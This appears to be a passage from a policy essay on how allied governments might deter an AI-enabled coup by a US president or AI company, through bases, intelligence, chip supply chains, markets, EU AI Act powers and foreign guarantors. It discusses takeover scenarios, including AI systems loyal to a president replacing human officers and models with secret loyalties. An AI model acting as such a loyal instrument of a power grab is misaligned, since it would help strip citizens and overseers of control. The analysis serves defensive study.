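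Trump halted Project Freedom after about 36 hours, when only two American-flagged ships had come through. He said publicly that he was pausing it to see whether he could reach a deal with Iran. Two American officials told NBC that he stopped it to regain access to Saudi airspace, according to Ynet's *Project Freedom halted after Saudi Arabia suspended US use*. One official said that in some cases there is effectively no other route.

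The Saudi refusal was harder to work around than the Spanish one. Tankers that left Rota could operate from another country, but fighters protecting ships in the Gulf had to be based nearby. Kuwait also refused, which removed an alternative. The timing helped too, because Trump had just begun the operation and could call it off without abandoning troops or admitting defeat.

According to New Lines Magazine's *How Allies Learned To Say No to Trump* (2026), Saudi Arabia quietly lifted its restrictions after another call between the two leaders. The Jerusalem Post's *US, Saudi Arabia clashed during Iran war over Operation Project Freedom*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, says the Saudis backed down because the White House threatened to withhold the interceptors they needed against Iranian missiles and drones. The administration then sought to restart the operation (Nukta), and by October,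 as Turse reports, it was running an escort programme in the strait.

Saudi Arabia therefore stopped an American operation temporarily but did not end the policy behind it. A delay could still be valuable during an attempted coup, since it might give Congress or the courts time to act. But an ally that depends on American weapons for its own defence may have to give in before Congress or the courts act.

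### How Washington responded

At a NATO meeting on 18 June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the European refusals "shameful" and said they had put American forces at risk. He also announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe, which should end in mid-December (South China Morning Post's *Hegseth blasts Nato for not giving US access to European bases* (2026)). The review's stated aim is to make Europe responsible for its own defence, but Hegseth's complaint about bases suggests that the governments that refused may have the most to fear from it.

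The News International's *Trump’s Hormuz operation sparks the biggest rift in US-Saudi relations in years* (2026) reports that Washington may reduce its forces in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait and send some capabilities to Israel. Retired General Frank McKenzie, who once commanded American forces in the Middle East, favours bases in Israel partly because he expects Israel to impose the fewest restrictions. Abrams's *Rising U.S. Casualties in the Iran War Should Force a Rethink* gives a second reason for moving forces, that the Gulf bases are within easy reach of Iranian missiles. Each refusal may therefore make the next one less effective, if Washington uses the time in between to find a host that won't object.

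In Spain the US government did the opposite. In late August it gave notice of work at Morón, the base it had not been allowed to use (Altman and Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain*). The plans include parking for nine more B-52 bombers. The work will cost between $25 million and $100 million and take about 1,038 days, according to *美军拟改造西班牙空军基地，将容纳更多B-52轰炸机* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It is part of a construction programme in Spain worth nearly $500 million. The US Air Force also plans to invest $4.2 billion in its bases in Britain, according to documents described in *U.S. Air Force Plans Major Investment into UK Bases* (Greet, 2026).

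Military planners may have started these projects long before the war, but they went ahead with the Spanish one after the refusal. This suggests that they value access to Spain even when Madrid can deny it, and that an ally can refuse one operation without losing the alliance.

According to New Lines Magazine, allies have learned to refuse Trump safely by giving procedural reasons and avoiding public arguments, as Italy did. But Trump withdrew 5,000 troops from Germany after its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that Iran was humiliating the United States. Quiet refusals are probably easier to sustain, but they would be a poor way to warn Americans about a coup. If Britain stopped cooperating with a president and blamed paperwork, few people in Washington would realise that it thought he was seizing power.

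### Libya, Iraq and the Caribbean

In April 1986 the United States bombed Libya in retaliation for an attack on a Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers. Britain let American F-111 bombers take off from its bases, but France and Spain closed their airspace to them. The bombers flew around Spain and through the Strait of Gibraltar, which added roughly 2,600 miles to the round trip. The crews spent about 13 hours in the air and refueled several times. The raid might have turned out differently if Britain had refused too, though the Americans also had carrier aircraft in the Mediterranean.

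Turkey's refusal in 2003 disrupted American plans much more. The Bush administration wanted to send about 62,000 troops through Turkey to invade Iraq from the north, and the Turkish government asked parliament to approve this. On 1 March, 264 members voted in favour, 250 voted against and 19 abstained. The motion needed a majority of all members present, so it failed by three votes. The US Army's 4th Infantry Division had its equipment on ships off the Turkish coast and had to send it to Kuwait instead. The invasion began less than three weeks later without the planned northern front.

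The Turkish vote suggests that a president would find it harder to win an ally's consent from a parliament than from one prime minister, especially if the public was hostile. Turkey's government had negotiated with Washington and had been promised a large aid package, yet members of its own party helped defeat the motion. Churchill, by contrast, gave Britain's consent to the atomic bombing of Japan without telling most of his own government. But a parliament can't easily vote on secret uses of AI.

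For years Britain helped the United States find boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, so that the Coast Guard could stop them and arrest the crews. In September 2025 the American armed forces began to destroy such boats and kill the people on board. CNN reported in November that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about the boats more than a month earlier, because it believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called the report false, and the British government would not discuss intelligence matters.

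If CNN was right, Washington lost some information about where the boats were, but the strikes continued. The pause may have kept Britain from sharing responsibility for the killings, but it may not have saved anyone. This is still the closest of these cases to a domestic abuse of power, because Britain objected to how the president was using its help even though the strikes did not threaten Britain.

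### What a president would need from allies at home

A president who used AI to take over the United States would not need Morón Air Base in Spain or Saudi airspace, because the data centres, the police and most of the armed forces are already in the country. If he dissolved Congress and Spain closed its bases to US forces in response, that would not affect any robots he was using in Washington.

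The hosts' motives would also be weaker. Saudi Arabia feared Iranian missiles, and Britain feared legal responsibility for an attack launched from its soil. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said any base used to attack Iran was a legitimate target. An American president who used AI to prosecute his opponents would give allies no comparable reason to act quickly.

Intelligence seems more relevant than airfields. For instance, a president might ask a friendly foreign agency to spy on his domestic opponents. An executive order bars American intelligence agencies from asking anyone else to do what their own rules forbid, but a president can change that order. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could refuse such requests and stop sharing what they already collect on Americans. This would deprive the president of some of the data an AI system might use to identify critics. However, he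 could get far more from American phone companies, government databases and social media, so the refusal would help only a little.

Allies could do more by refusing to support a false story. In the executive coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine, the leader blames a foreign power for a cyberattack he ordered. American and allied agencies have often jointly named the government behind a cyberattack, so journalists and members of Congress would notice if Britain, Canada and Australia refused to join the accusation. If the three countries published evidence against it, judges could use that evidence when reviewing any state of emergency he declared.

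Allies can refuse in this way without controlling any territory or machinery in the United States. But they need evidence of their own, and AI that was very good at hacking might leave convincing traces that pointed to the wrong country. They also need to speak openly, because a pause as discreet as the one CNN described would leave the president's story unchallenged.

Withdrawing other forms of cooperation would do serious harm but put little direct pressure on a president at home. Radar stations in Greenland and northern England help warn the United States of missile attacks, and the Pine Gap station in Australia supports American spy satellites. Shutting them down would badly hurt the American armed forces and leave ordinary Americans and the allies less safe, but it would not change the president's control over domestic AI.

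### Could the threat deter the people around him?

The best reply to this pessimism is that generals and intelligence chiefs care about the bases, even if a president might not. They have spent their careers working with allies, and the planned investments in Spain and Britain show how much the armed forces still want foreign bases. The allies could announce in advance that they would end military and intelligence cooperation with any American government that dissolved Congress or defied the courts. An officer deciding whether to go along with the president would then know that, if the president succeeded, the United States could lose most of its position in Europe and Asia.

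The announcement might also help officers coordinate. As Davidson explains, soldiers tend to side with whoever they expect to win. If twenty allied governments publicly refused to recognise the president's actions, each officer could see that the takeover faced serious opposition, and would know that the others had seen it too. This might embolden officers already inclined to refuse an unlawful order.

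The threat would have to be believable, but allies depend heavily on the network they would be threatening to leave. A government in eastern Europe that relies on American troops to deter Russia would be risking its survival to defend the US Constitution. Washington can also cut off cooperation first. In March 2025 it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week during a dispute over peace talks, and the interceptor threat against Saudi Arabia seems to have worked within days.

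Allies might be more credible if they threatened to end particular kinds of cooperation rather than all cooperation. They could keep the missile-warning radars running while they stopped sharing other intelligence and closed their airfields to missions outside NATO. They could also promise to restore full cooperation as soon as the president obeyed the courts, which would give officials a reason to press him to comply.

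This kind of deterrence is also weaker against a president who already wants to leave the alliance. Hegseth's review might remove some American forces from Europe anyway, and officials who saw the alliance as a burden would not fear losing it. A president could appoint such people to senior posts before making any obvious move to concentrate power.

AI could be the biggest obstacle, because the threat works only by influencing people whose cooperation the president needs. While human officers command the army and human analysts run the intelligence agencies, allies could give them another reason to refuse to cooperate. Once AI systems loyal to the president could do those jobs, the threat might no longer work.

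## Chips, money and markets as leverage over a government or a company

An ally that closes an airfield puts pressure on a president mainly through his generals. Allies also supply things that American AI developers need, including chipmaking machines, memory, capital, customers and researchers.

MacAskill's note for Forethought lists five economic threats that allies could use to persuade the United States to join an international project. They could withhold chips or chipmaking machines, supply China instead, bar their citizens from American AI projects, close their markets to American AI, or start a rival programme. He thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because Washington would still control most of what the project did. Allies who used the same threats to stop a seizure of power would be asking a president to give up far more, so the threats would need to be much more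 credible.

The table gives rough estimates of how each threat would work in a crisis.

| Threat | Time before it hurts | Who is hurt more | Is it believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop selling chipmaking machines | A year or more | The ally at first, the United States later | Barely |
| Stop servicing machines or shipping chips | Weeks to months | Both, and most of the world economy | Only in an extreme emergency |
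| Supply China instead | A year or more | Both | Barely |
| Bar citizens from American projects | Weeks, if they obey | The citizens | No |
| Close markets to American AI | Days to months | Whoever depends more on the trade | Yes, if several large economies act together |
| Build a rival programme | Several years | The allies, who pay for it | As a long-term plan, but not as a threat |

### How an AI chip is made

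American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips, using software that also comes mainly from American firms. TSMC makes most of these chips at its plants in Taiwan. It coats a silicon disc with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and projects a circuit pattern onto it. It washes away part of the photoresist, etches the surface underneath, and repeats the process for the next layer. Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist and many of the machines that apply it.

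The hardest chipmaking equipment to replace is the machine that projects circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the most advanced chips require. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan explains that a laser from the German firm Trumpf strikes droplets of tin about 50,000 times a second, and the hot tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so mirrors guide it through a vacuum. Only the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. ASML produces about 70 EUV machines a year.

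Finally, a manufacturer packages the processor with stacks of fast memory, most of which come from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. The American company Micron also makes this memory, but probably not enough to replace the two Korean companies.

A few allies acting together could stop most production of advanced AI chips, and so could the United States. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds the light source for ASML's EUV machines, and another subsidiary in San Jose makes tools for finding defects. ASML makes these machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Under the foreign direct product rule, the Commerce Department can also control exports of foreign goods made with American technology or software.

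If the Dutch withheld EUV machines and Washington responded by cutting off Cymer's parts, American chipmakers would still not get the machines. But ASML could not sell them to anyone else, and the Netherlands might lose its most valuable company. Dylan compares this to mutually assured destruction, but thinks the Dutch would probably fare worse than the United States once Washington also used its financial and security leverage.

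### What ASML has been worth to the Dutch

Between 2022 and 2024, Washington pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China some of its older chipmaking machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior officials from both governments to find out whether ASML had given the Dutch any leverage.

The Dutch seem to have gained very little leverage over Washington from their chipmaking machines. They restricted exports of the best ones in 2023, and officials said they would not have done so as early without American pressure. When Washington wanted to cover less advanced models, it asserted its own jurisdiction over them, and the Dutch later brought their rules into line. American officials could have used the foreign direct product rule, which one of them called a "pistol on the table", from the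 start. They held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and none of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

This is worrying for anyone who hopes to use chips to restrain a president, because a president who was seizing power would probably care less about alliances than Biden did. However, the Dutch were defending sales to China and never threatened to withhold machines from American customers. A government that feared an American dictator with AGI might take risks that it would not take to protect a company's revenue.

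Dylan suggests three conditions for real leverage. The ally must control something the stronger country can't easily replace, losing it must hurt the stronger country more than withholding it hurts the ally, and the ally must be able to withstand retaliation for long enough. The Netherlands easily meets the first condition because of ASML, but on its own it probably doesn't meet the other two.

The Dutch government also can't assume that ASML will follow its wishes. China's share of the company's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, and the scale of the shipments surprised Dutch officials. Liu and Turobov (2026) argue more generally in *AI supply chain country report* that a government doesn't control an activity just because the company doing it has its headquarters or a factory in the country.

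The dispute had grown more heated by the end of 2026. Members of Congress from both parties had proposed the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If an ally did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that ally's equipment (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Companies that disobeyed could lose access to American components, software or customers (Tom's Hardware, *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance*, 2026).

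The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026), and in early December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced his own appeal (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

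If the US bill to restrict ASML passes, the Dutch plan to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the European Union, according to a Reuters report cited in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). So they are at least discussing retaliation, which American officials did not fear a few years earlier. But their aim is to protect ASML's business in China, which the company expects to provide about a fifth of its sales this year.

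### Years, months and weeks

If ASML stopped selling new machines to TSMC and other chipmakers, they could keep making chips with their existing machines but would have trouble expanding. American AI companies might notice a shortage a year or more later.

Stopping spare parts and service would work much faster. ASML employs about 10,000 people to support its customers and estimates that an idle machine can cost a chipmaker thousands of euros a minute (ASML's *Customer support*). The company has also told the Dutch government that it can disable its EUV machines remotely, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Evertiq's *ASML*. Even if ASML did not do so, the machines would stop working without its technicians.

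But most of these machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the Netherlands would be shutting down factories in friendly countries to put pressure on Washington. Europe would run short of chips too. Taiwan could target the United States more precisely by withholding finished chips, but it relies on American help against China, so it may be the least able of these countries to carry out such a threat.

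Even a complete halt to chip deliveries would leave the installed chips running. If American AI companies were doubling their stock of chips every year when deliveries stopped, they would have about 8% fewer chips than expected after six weeks and 50% fewer after a year. That would seriously hinder anyone still training better models, but a president who already had a good enough model could seize power within those six weeks without new chips.

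The threat is more relevant to an executive coup that takes years. A president who expected to need much better AI in two years' time might worry about losing his supply of chips. But at that point he would only be taking early steps, such as a suspicious appointment or a new surveillance contract, and few governments would wreck the world's chip industry over those.

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, is more positive about supply-chain leverage. It argues that this leverage is most valuable if AI progress is fast and the best American systems are far ahead of cheap alternatives, because Washington would then have both the means and the motive to cut allies off. However, the leverage it describes is meant to preserve allies' access to American AI. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a country may be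 able to use its leverage only once before others find new suppliers. If so, an ally may prefer to save its one big threat for protecting that access.

### China, researchers and a rival programme

Supplying China instead would hurt the allies as well as the United States. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and a Chinese factory would need a long time to install one and learn to use it. An American president could also use the threat to rally the country behind him by accusing the allies of arming its main rival.

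In *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, the Dutch commentator Boekestijn (2026) wants to deny the United States ASML machines unless Europe gets access to advanced American AI, and to talk to China if that fails. He mainly worries that European companies will fall behind, so a president could satisfy him by restoring access to the AI.

Allied governments could bar their citizens from working on American projects, but this would give them less leverage than it first appears. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this figure includes people who moved to California long ago, some of whom are now American citizens. Their original governments could ask them to come home, but a democracy would struggle to punish those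 who refused. A walkout would also have to happen before AI took over most of the research, because after that the company could probably do without them.

A rival programme would give allies an alternative to American AI, but they could not build one during a crisis. The blueprint projects that the computers for a leading AI project will cost about $21 billion in 2028 and that a single training run will cost $6.6 billion. Anton Leicht estimates that a full frontier laboratory outside the United States would cost far more, at $500 billion, according to guywj in *The Future’s Not Set*.

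Construction has also been slow. In 2025 the blueprint projected that five large European computing centres, known as gigafactories, would be ready by 2027. They are now due to start running in mid-2028, according to Huxiu's *拼不过中美，又不甘依附* (2026), a Chinese digest of a Brookings report. If AGI arrives before they are ready, a president could ignore the threat.

### The Greenland tariffs

In January 2026 Europe threatened to restrict American access to its markets, and within days President Trump dropped a demand over Greenland, a Danish territory he wanted the United States to own. On 17 January he had announced tariffs on eight European countries that had sent troops there. The tariffs would start at 10% on 1 February and rise to 25% by 1 June if the countries did not support an American purchase, according to CSIS's *Why Economic Coercion Over Greenland Would Backfire*.

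The EU stopped work on finalising a trade deal with the United States (Washington Examiner's *As Trump races to a Greenland deal, the buck stops*). It also had tariffs ready on €93 billion of American exports. Emmanuel Macron wanted to go further and use the EU's anti-coercion instrument, a law that would let it restrict American companies' access to the European market (Euronews' *Trump suspends European tariffs after framework Greenland deal agreed* (2026)). Germany was more hesitant, according to Parrock's *EU to stay 'cordial' with US after Trump's Greenland threats* (2026).

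On 21 January Trump ruled out taking Greenland by force, and within hours he dropped the tariffs, saying that he and Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, had agreed the framework of a deal. The two sides then negotiated over access to bases, mining and foreign investment in Greenland. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *On Greenland, Europe stood up, Trump blinked* (2026), the White House says the framework was the only reason Trump withdrew the tariffs. But a 1951 treaty already gave American forces wide access to the island, and Danish and other NATO leaders had been making similar offers for weeks.

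European leaders credit their own firmness for Trump's apparent change of course. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it seemed to come after he realised that European tariffs could take effect in February. He also faced opposition from both parties in Congress in an election year.

The financial markets may have mattered most. American shares fell by 2.1% on 20 January, less than a day before Trump backed down (Bloomberg's *Trump’s Tariff Backpedal Rewards Faithful TACO Dip Buyers* (2026)). The interest rate on ten-year government bonds also reached a five-month high. Brookings' *What follows President Trump's decision to step back* gives weight to both the markets and the prospect of European countermeasures.

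These explanations overlap, because investors were partly afraid of what Europe would do. But they had reason to sell even if Europe did nothing, since Americans bear about 96% of the cost of American tariffs, according to research cited by CSIS. The episode is good evidence that fast, visible economic damage can make a president back down, and weaker evidence that European threats can do so alone. It also didn't test Europe's unity, because Trump retreated before European governments had to choose between the French and German approaches.

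A president in the middle of a coup would be harder to pressure into backing down. Trump could drop the tariffs and lose very little, but a president who had dissolved Congress might go to prison if he gave in. Congress and the coming election also helped restrain Trump, and a coup would remove those constraints.

Europe would also have a weaker legal case. The EU's anti-coercion instrument covers economic pressure on the EU or its members, and a US president who jailed domestic opponents would not be putting economic pressure on Europe. The EU could impose ordinary foreign-policy sanctions instead, but all 27 governments would have to agree.

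Investors would react without waiting for governments. If they expected a dictator to seize companies or start a trade war, they might sell American shares and bonds on the first day. Allies could add to these fears by announcing in advance how they would respond.

Allies would find it harder to use their holdings of American government debt directly as leverage. The countries involved in the Greenland dispute hold more than $1.7 trillion of it, but most belongs to pension funds and private managers with duties to their own investors. One Danish pension fund announced a sale, but of only $100 million.

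### Would allies act together?

The most obvious remedy for each ally's weakness is to combine their threats. Guywj proposes a coalition that would pool ASML's machines, Korean memory, Japanese equipment and other countries' strengths. This should help with Dylan's second and third conditions, because Washington would lose more at once and would have to retaliate against several large economies. Guywj notes that nobody has properly tried this, and that the United States might break up the coalition one member at a time.

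Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can preserve some real choice over technology. It recommends "modular sovereignty", which means keeping alternatives in the most important areas and accepting dependence elsewhere. This would make it harder for Washington to punish an ally, mainly by helping the ally run its own hospitals and factories, but it would not give the ally a say in how a president used AI within the United States.

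So far, allies have been more willing to join American supply-chain plans than to organise against them. On 23 June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chips and AI, while its trade minister was in Washington lobbying against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The European Commission signed for the EU the same week (European Commission 2026, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*). The US order cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's two best models was still in force at the time.

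The Dutch government says joining Pax Silica will strengthen the country's economic security and help it keep its leading role in chips (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI*, 2026). Those are sensible reasons to join, but an ally that cooperates more closely also loses more if it breaks off the cooperation.

Preparing to use chips as leverage is itself risky. The political scientist Henry Farrell argues that when every country tries to exploit its position in the supply chain, everyone becomes less secure (Farrell 2026, *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*). An American president might respond to an allied chip coalition by funding replacements for its members' products, which would reduce their leverage in a later crisis.

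### A company as the target

Allies have a better chance of restraining the head of an AI company, at least while the company still needs money. In Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's scenario, the company raises trillions of dollars before it attacks the government. Some of that money would probably come from abroad. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic, for example, and Japan's SoftBank is a major investor in OpenAI. Investors can refuse to invest more even if they have few votes.

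Foreign customers are also a source of leverage. The United States exported $295 billion of services to the EU in 2024, according to CSIS, and companies such as Google and Microsoft use their European profits to help pay for data centres in America. Google is also exposed through its staff, since its main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is headquartered in London.

Allied regulators can act without a treaty or Washington's consent. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) draws attention to this kind of power, which comes from rules and market access and does not require a country to build its own AI.

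The EU's AI Act gives regulators more specific powers over companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever those companies are based. If a company trains a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The company must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Under the act, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model through direct access or its source code, and require the company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model or remove it from the European market. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

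The fines alone would not deter someone who hoped to take over the United States. If a company earned $100 billion a year, a quarter of it in the EU, the largest fine would be $3 billion, while losing the European market would cost $25 billion a year. A chief executive who was about to succeed might accept even that loss. The loss would worry the company's investors and staff much more, and they might be able to stop him if they found out about his plan early enough.

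A European evaluation could also help Americans by revealing a secret loyalty in a model the company sold in both places. The EU's code of practice for these models focuses on four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also mentions concentration of power among the risks companies should consider. But the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the EU, so the Commission would have to connect a plot in Washington to harm in Europe. The company could also sell Europeans a different model from the one it used at home.

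The act mostly does not cover models that a company uses only internally. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also excludes a company's own model if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

Under these conditions, the act might cover an unreleased model that helped run a service sold in Europe. A model that advised the chief executive on how to disable the American government would affect many people's rights, but European officials would have to learn that it existed. It is also unclear whether the act would protect the rights of people outside the EU. The act therefore does little about exclusive access to unreleased models.

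### When the company and the White House act together

Allied pressure on a company works best when the company's own government is neutral or hostile to it. If the president is the company's partner, he can retaliate on its behalf. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules and taxes he thought discriminated against American technology companies. The European Commission might hesitate to withdraw a leading model from the EU market if it expected a trade war in response, and might be more reluctant still if European hospitals and banks used that model every day.

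The president could also replace the lost revenue with government contracts. In the hypothetical case above, $25 billion a year would be a huge loss for the company but a small fraction of US defence spending. He could also protect the company from American regulators, so that foreign regulators would have to act alone.

Foreign business could still make the partnership harder to form. If the president asked for a model loyal to him personally, the company's chief executive would have to consider how customers in London, Tokyo and Berlin would react if they found out. If allied governments had already promised to ban any such model, the chief executive would have a commercial reason to refuse, which might be easier to defend to the board than a political one.

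Allies could also support a company that refused US government demands. A company in Anthropic's position during its dispute with the Pentagon would find it easier to hold out if allied governments bought more of its services or offered it capital and computers. However, the president could stop the company from serving these foreign customers by forbidding it to export its models, as the Commerce Department did in June.

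## Foreign guarantors of a country's constitution

A country could agree in advance to have an external guarantor, a foreign state or body charged with upholding its constitutional order. Without such an agreement, allies who threaten to close bases or withhold chips are improvising in a crisis. A guarantor leaves local people to govern, unlike an occupier, but has an agreed duty to act against a coup, which an ally that only disapproves does not.

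A foreign guarantor can become an occupier. In a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the constitution of newly independent Cyprus. Greece's military rulers backed a coup there in July 1974, and Turkey invaded five days later, citing the treaty. Turkish troops still hold the north of the island. Britain had bases on Cyprus but did not use force to restore the constitution.

Other guarantors have done better, including one that a medieval city hired by the year.

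### Genoa's hired magistrate

In the twelfth century two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, dominated the Italian city-state of Genoa. They fought civil wars from 1164 to 1169 and from 1189 to 1194 over control of the city and its profitable trading rights around the Mediterranean. From 1194 the Genoese were governed by a podestà, a foreigner who served as chief administrator, judge and military commander, usually for one year.

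In *Building a State*, the economic historian Avner Greif uses game theory to explain why the clans stopped fighting. The podestà brought his own soldiers, but fewer than either clan had. Suppose each clan has 100 soldiers and the podestà has 30. If one clan attacks, he joins the defenders, and the attackers face 130 soldiers. Each clan expects this, so neither attacks.

The podestà was also too weak to make himself dictator, because either clan could defeat him. His weakness also discouraged him from helping one clan attack the other. Their combined 130 soldiers would beat the other clan's 100, but the winning clan would then outnumber him and have little reason to pay what it had promised, so he was better off collecting his generous salary. The arrangement worked only while the clans were roughly equal and the clan under attack was willing to fight.

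Strict rules kept Genoa's podestà from forming local ties. A council whose members came from different districts chose him, so that no clan could control the choice. Neither he nor his close relatives could marry Genoese, buy property, do business or socialise in the city. He moved from one quarter to another until the city built him a residence. At the end of his term he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors, who could fine him, examined his conduct. Then he and his soldiers had to leave and stay away for several years.

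No podestà ever tried to take over Genoa. The city's long-distance trade grew by at least 6% a year between 1191 and 1214, up from 3% a year over the previous three decades. Historians disagree about how much of the peace to credit to the podestà's soldiers. Vito Vitale thought the podestà was just a professional administrator and that the clans kept the peace because they gained from cooperating. But as Greif points out, the same gains had not prevented the civil wars. Others think the podestà imposed peace by force, but that doesn't explain why he never used it to become dictator. Greif's account avoids both problems, though it relies on a model fitted to one city's history.

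It mattered that the podestà was an outsider. In Pisa, a local clan controlled the office by 1199, and the Pisans began appointing foreigners only after a war in 1237. It also mattered that he did not work for a foreign ruler. Genoa's podestà of 1194 was an agent of Emperor Henry VI, who wanted the city's ships for his conquest of Sicily. When the podestà died on the campaign, the Genoese chose a successor without asking the emperor, and they kept choosing their own even after Henry threatened to treat the city as rebellious.

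An allied government with a veto over American AGI would be more like Henry VI than like the podestàs the Genoese chose for themselves. A closer equivalent to the podestàs would be foreign experts whom Congress hired for a single term and who took no orders from their own governments. They would have less leverage than a government, but Americans might trust them more.

Genoa's podestà system broke down in 1339. The podestà had kept the clans from fighting but had no reason to disarm them, and growing trade kept making control of the city more valuable. Genoa went through 39 revolts and civil wars in the next two centuries. This constitution lasted 145 years, longer than most, but AGI could raise the value of controlling the United States much faster than trade raised the value of controlling Genoa.

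### The commission that Guatemala invited and expelled

In 2007 a UN-backed commission against impunity, known by its Spanish initials, CICIG, began work in Guatemala. The UN had set it up after appeals from Guatemalan civil society groups. Its job of investigating organised crime and corruption was narrower than guarding a constitution, but it ended up investigating two presidents. It had foreign investigators and funding but relied on Guatemalan prosecutors and police to act on its findings.

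On 16 April 2015, with the commission's backing, police and prosecutors moved against several senior officials over a customs fraud called La Línea, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. The case also implicated President Otto Pérez Molina and his vice-president. Massive street protests forced both to resign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Guatemala is expelling entire anti-corruption team investigating its president* (2019).

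Thelma Aldana, attorney general from 2014 to 2018, was an unusually willing partner to the commission, and Americas Quarterly describes her as a close collaborator. Without her office, the commission's evidence might have ended up in a report that the government could ignore.

Jimmy Morales, a television comedian, won the next election on the slogan "not corrupt, not a thief". The International Crisis Group notes that the case against Pérez Molina helped Morales come to power and that Morales supported the commission at first. He turned against it after it brought fraud charges against his son and brother and began to investigate him. In 2017 he tried to expel its head, Iván Velásquez.

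In January 2019 Morales ended the commission's mandate, accusing it of violating Guatemala's sovereignty. The country's Constitutional Court overruled him, and the commission resumed its work with the courts in late February, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Guatemalan President's Dispute with the U.N. Commission Against Impunity (CICIG)*. But the mandate had to be renewed every two years, and Morales refused to renew it, so the commission closed that September.

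Guatemala's courts could protect the UN-backed anti-corruption commission, CICIG, from an illegal dismissal, but not from a president who let its mandate run out. Iván Velásquez led the commission for six years, which made it easy for President Jimmy Morales to present the dispute as a quarrel with one foreigner. Medieval Genoa replaced its podestà, a chief magistrate recruited from abroad, every year but kept the office. Allied inspection of American AGI would be better protected if individual inspectors served short terms and the inspectorate continued until Congress voted to end it.

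### Paraguay's neighbours

On 22 April 1996 President Carlos Wasmosy of Paraguay dismissed the army commander, General Lino Oviedo, who refused to step down. The country had been a democracy for only seven years. The US embassy made the first official statement on the crisis, and the embassies of Brazil and Argentina followed. After threats against the presidential residence, Wasmosy spent the night in the US embassy.

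The air force, the navy and the police sided with the government the next day. A Brazilian general who had once been Oviedo's instructor telephoned him with a warning from Brazil's president that a coup would bring severe economic and political sanctions. Paraguay could not easily ignore this threat, because Brazil's economy was dozens of times larger and both countries belonged to Mercosur, a South American trade bloc.

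Stromberg (1997), in *Did Regional Integration Save Democracy in Paraguay?*, interviewed sixteen Paraguayan politicians, academics, journalists and leaders of social movements about these events. He concludes that foreign support did the most to resolve the crisis, and that the crowds would never have dared to come out without it. But one interviewee thought the immediate danger had more or less passed by the second day, and credited the loyal armed services, parliament and the public as well as foreign governments. The general may already have been losing when Brazil's threat reached him.

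The foreign diplomats also accepted a compromise that many Paraguayans rejected. To get Oviedo out of the army, Wasmosy offered to make him minister of defence. Most of the ambassadors disliked the idea but accepted it as a domestic matter, and the head of the Organization of American States actively supported it. Both houses of parliament prepared resolutions against the appointment, and a crowd of up to 10,000 gathered outside the government palace. On 25 April Wasmosy gave in to this domestic opposition and withdrew the offer.

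Allies might make a similar choice in an American crisis. A deal that left a president in office with control of the AI, in return for a promise to hold elections, would calm markets and restore allies' access. They might well accept it unless Americans with more to lose were able to object.

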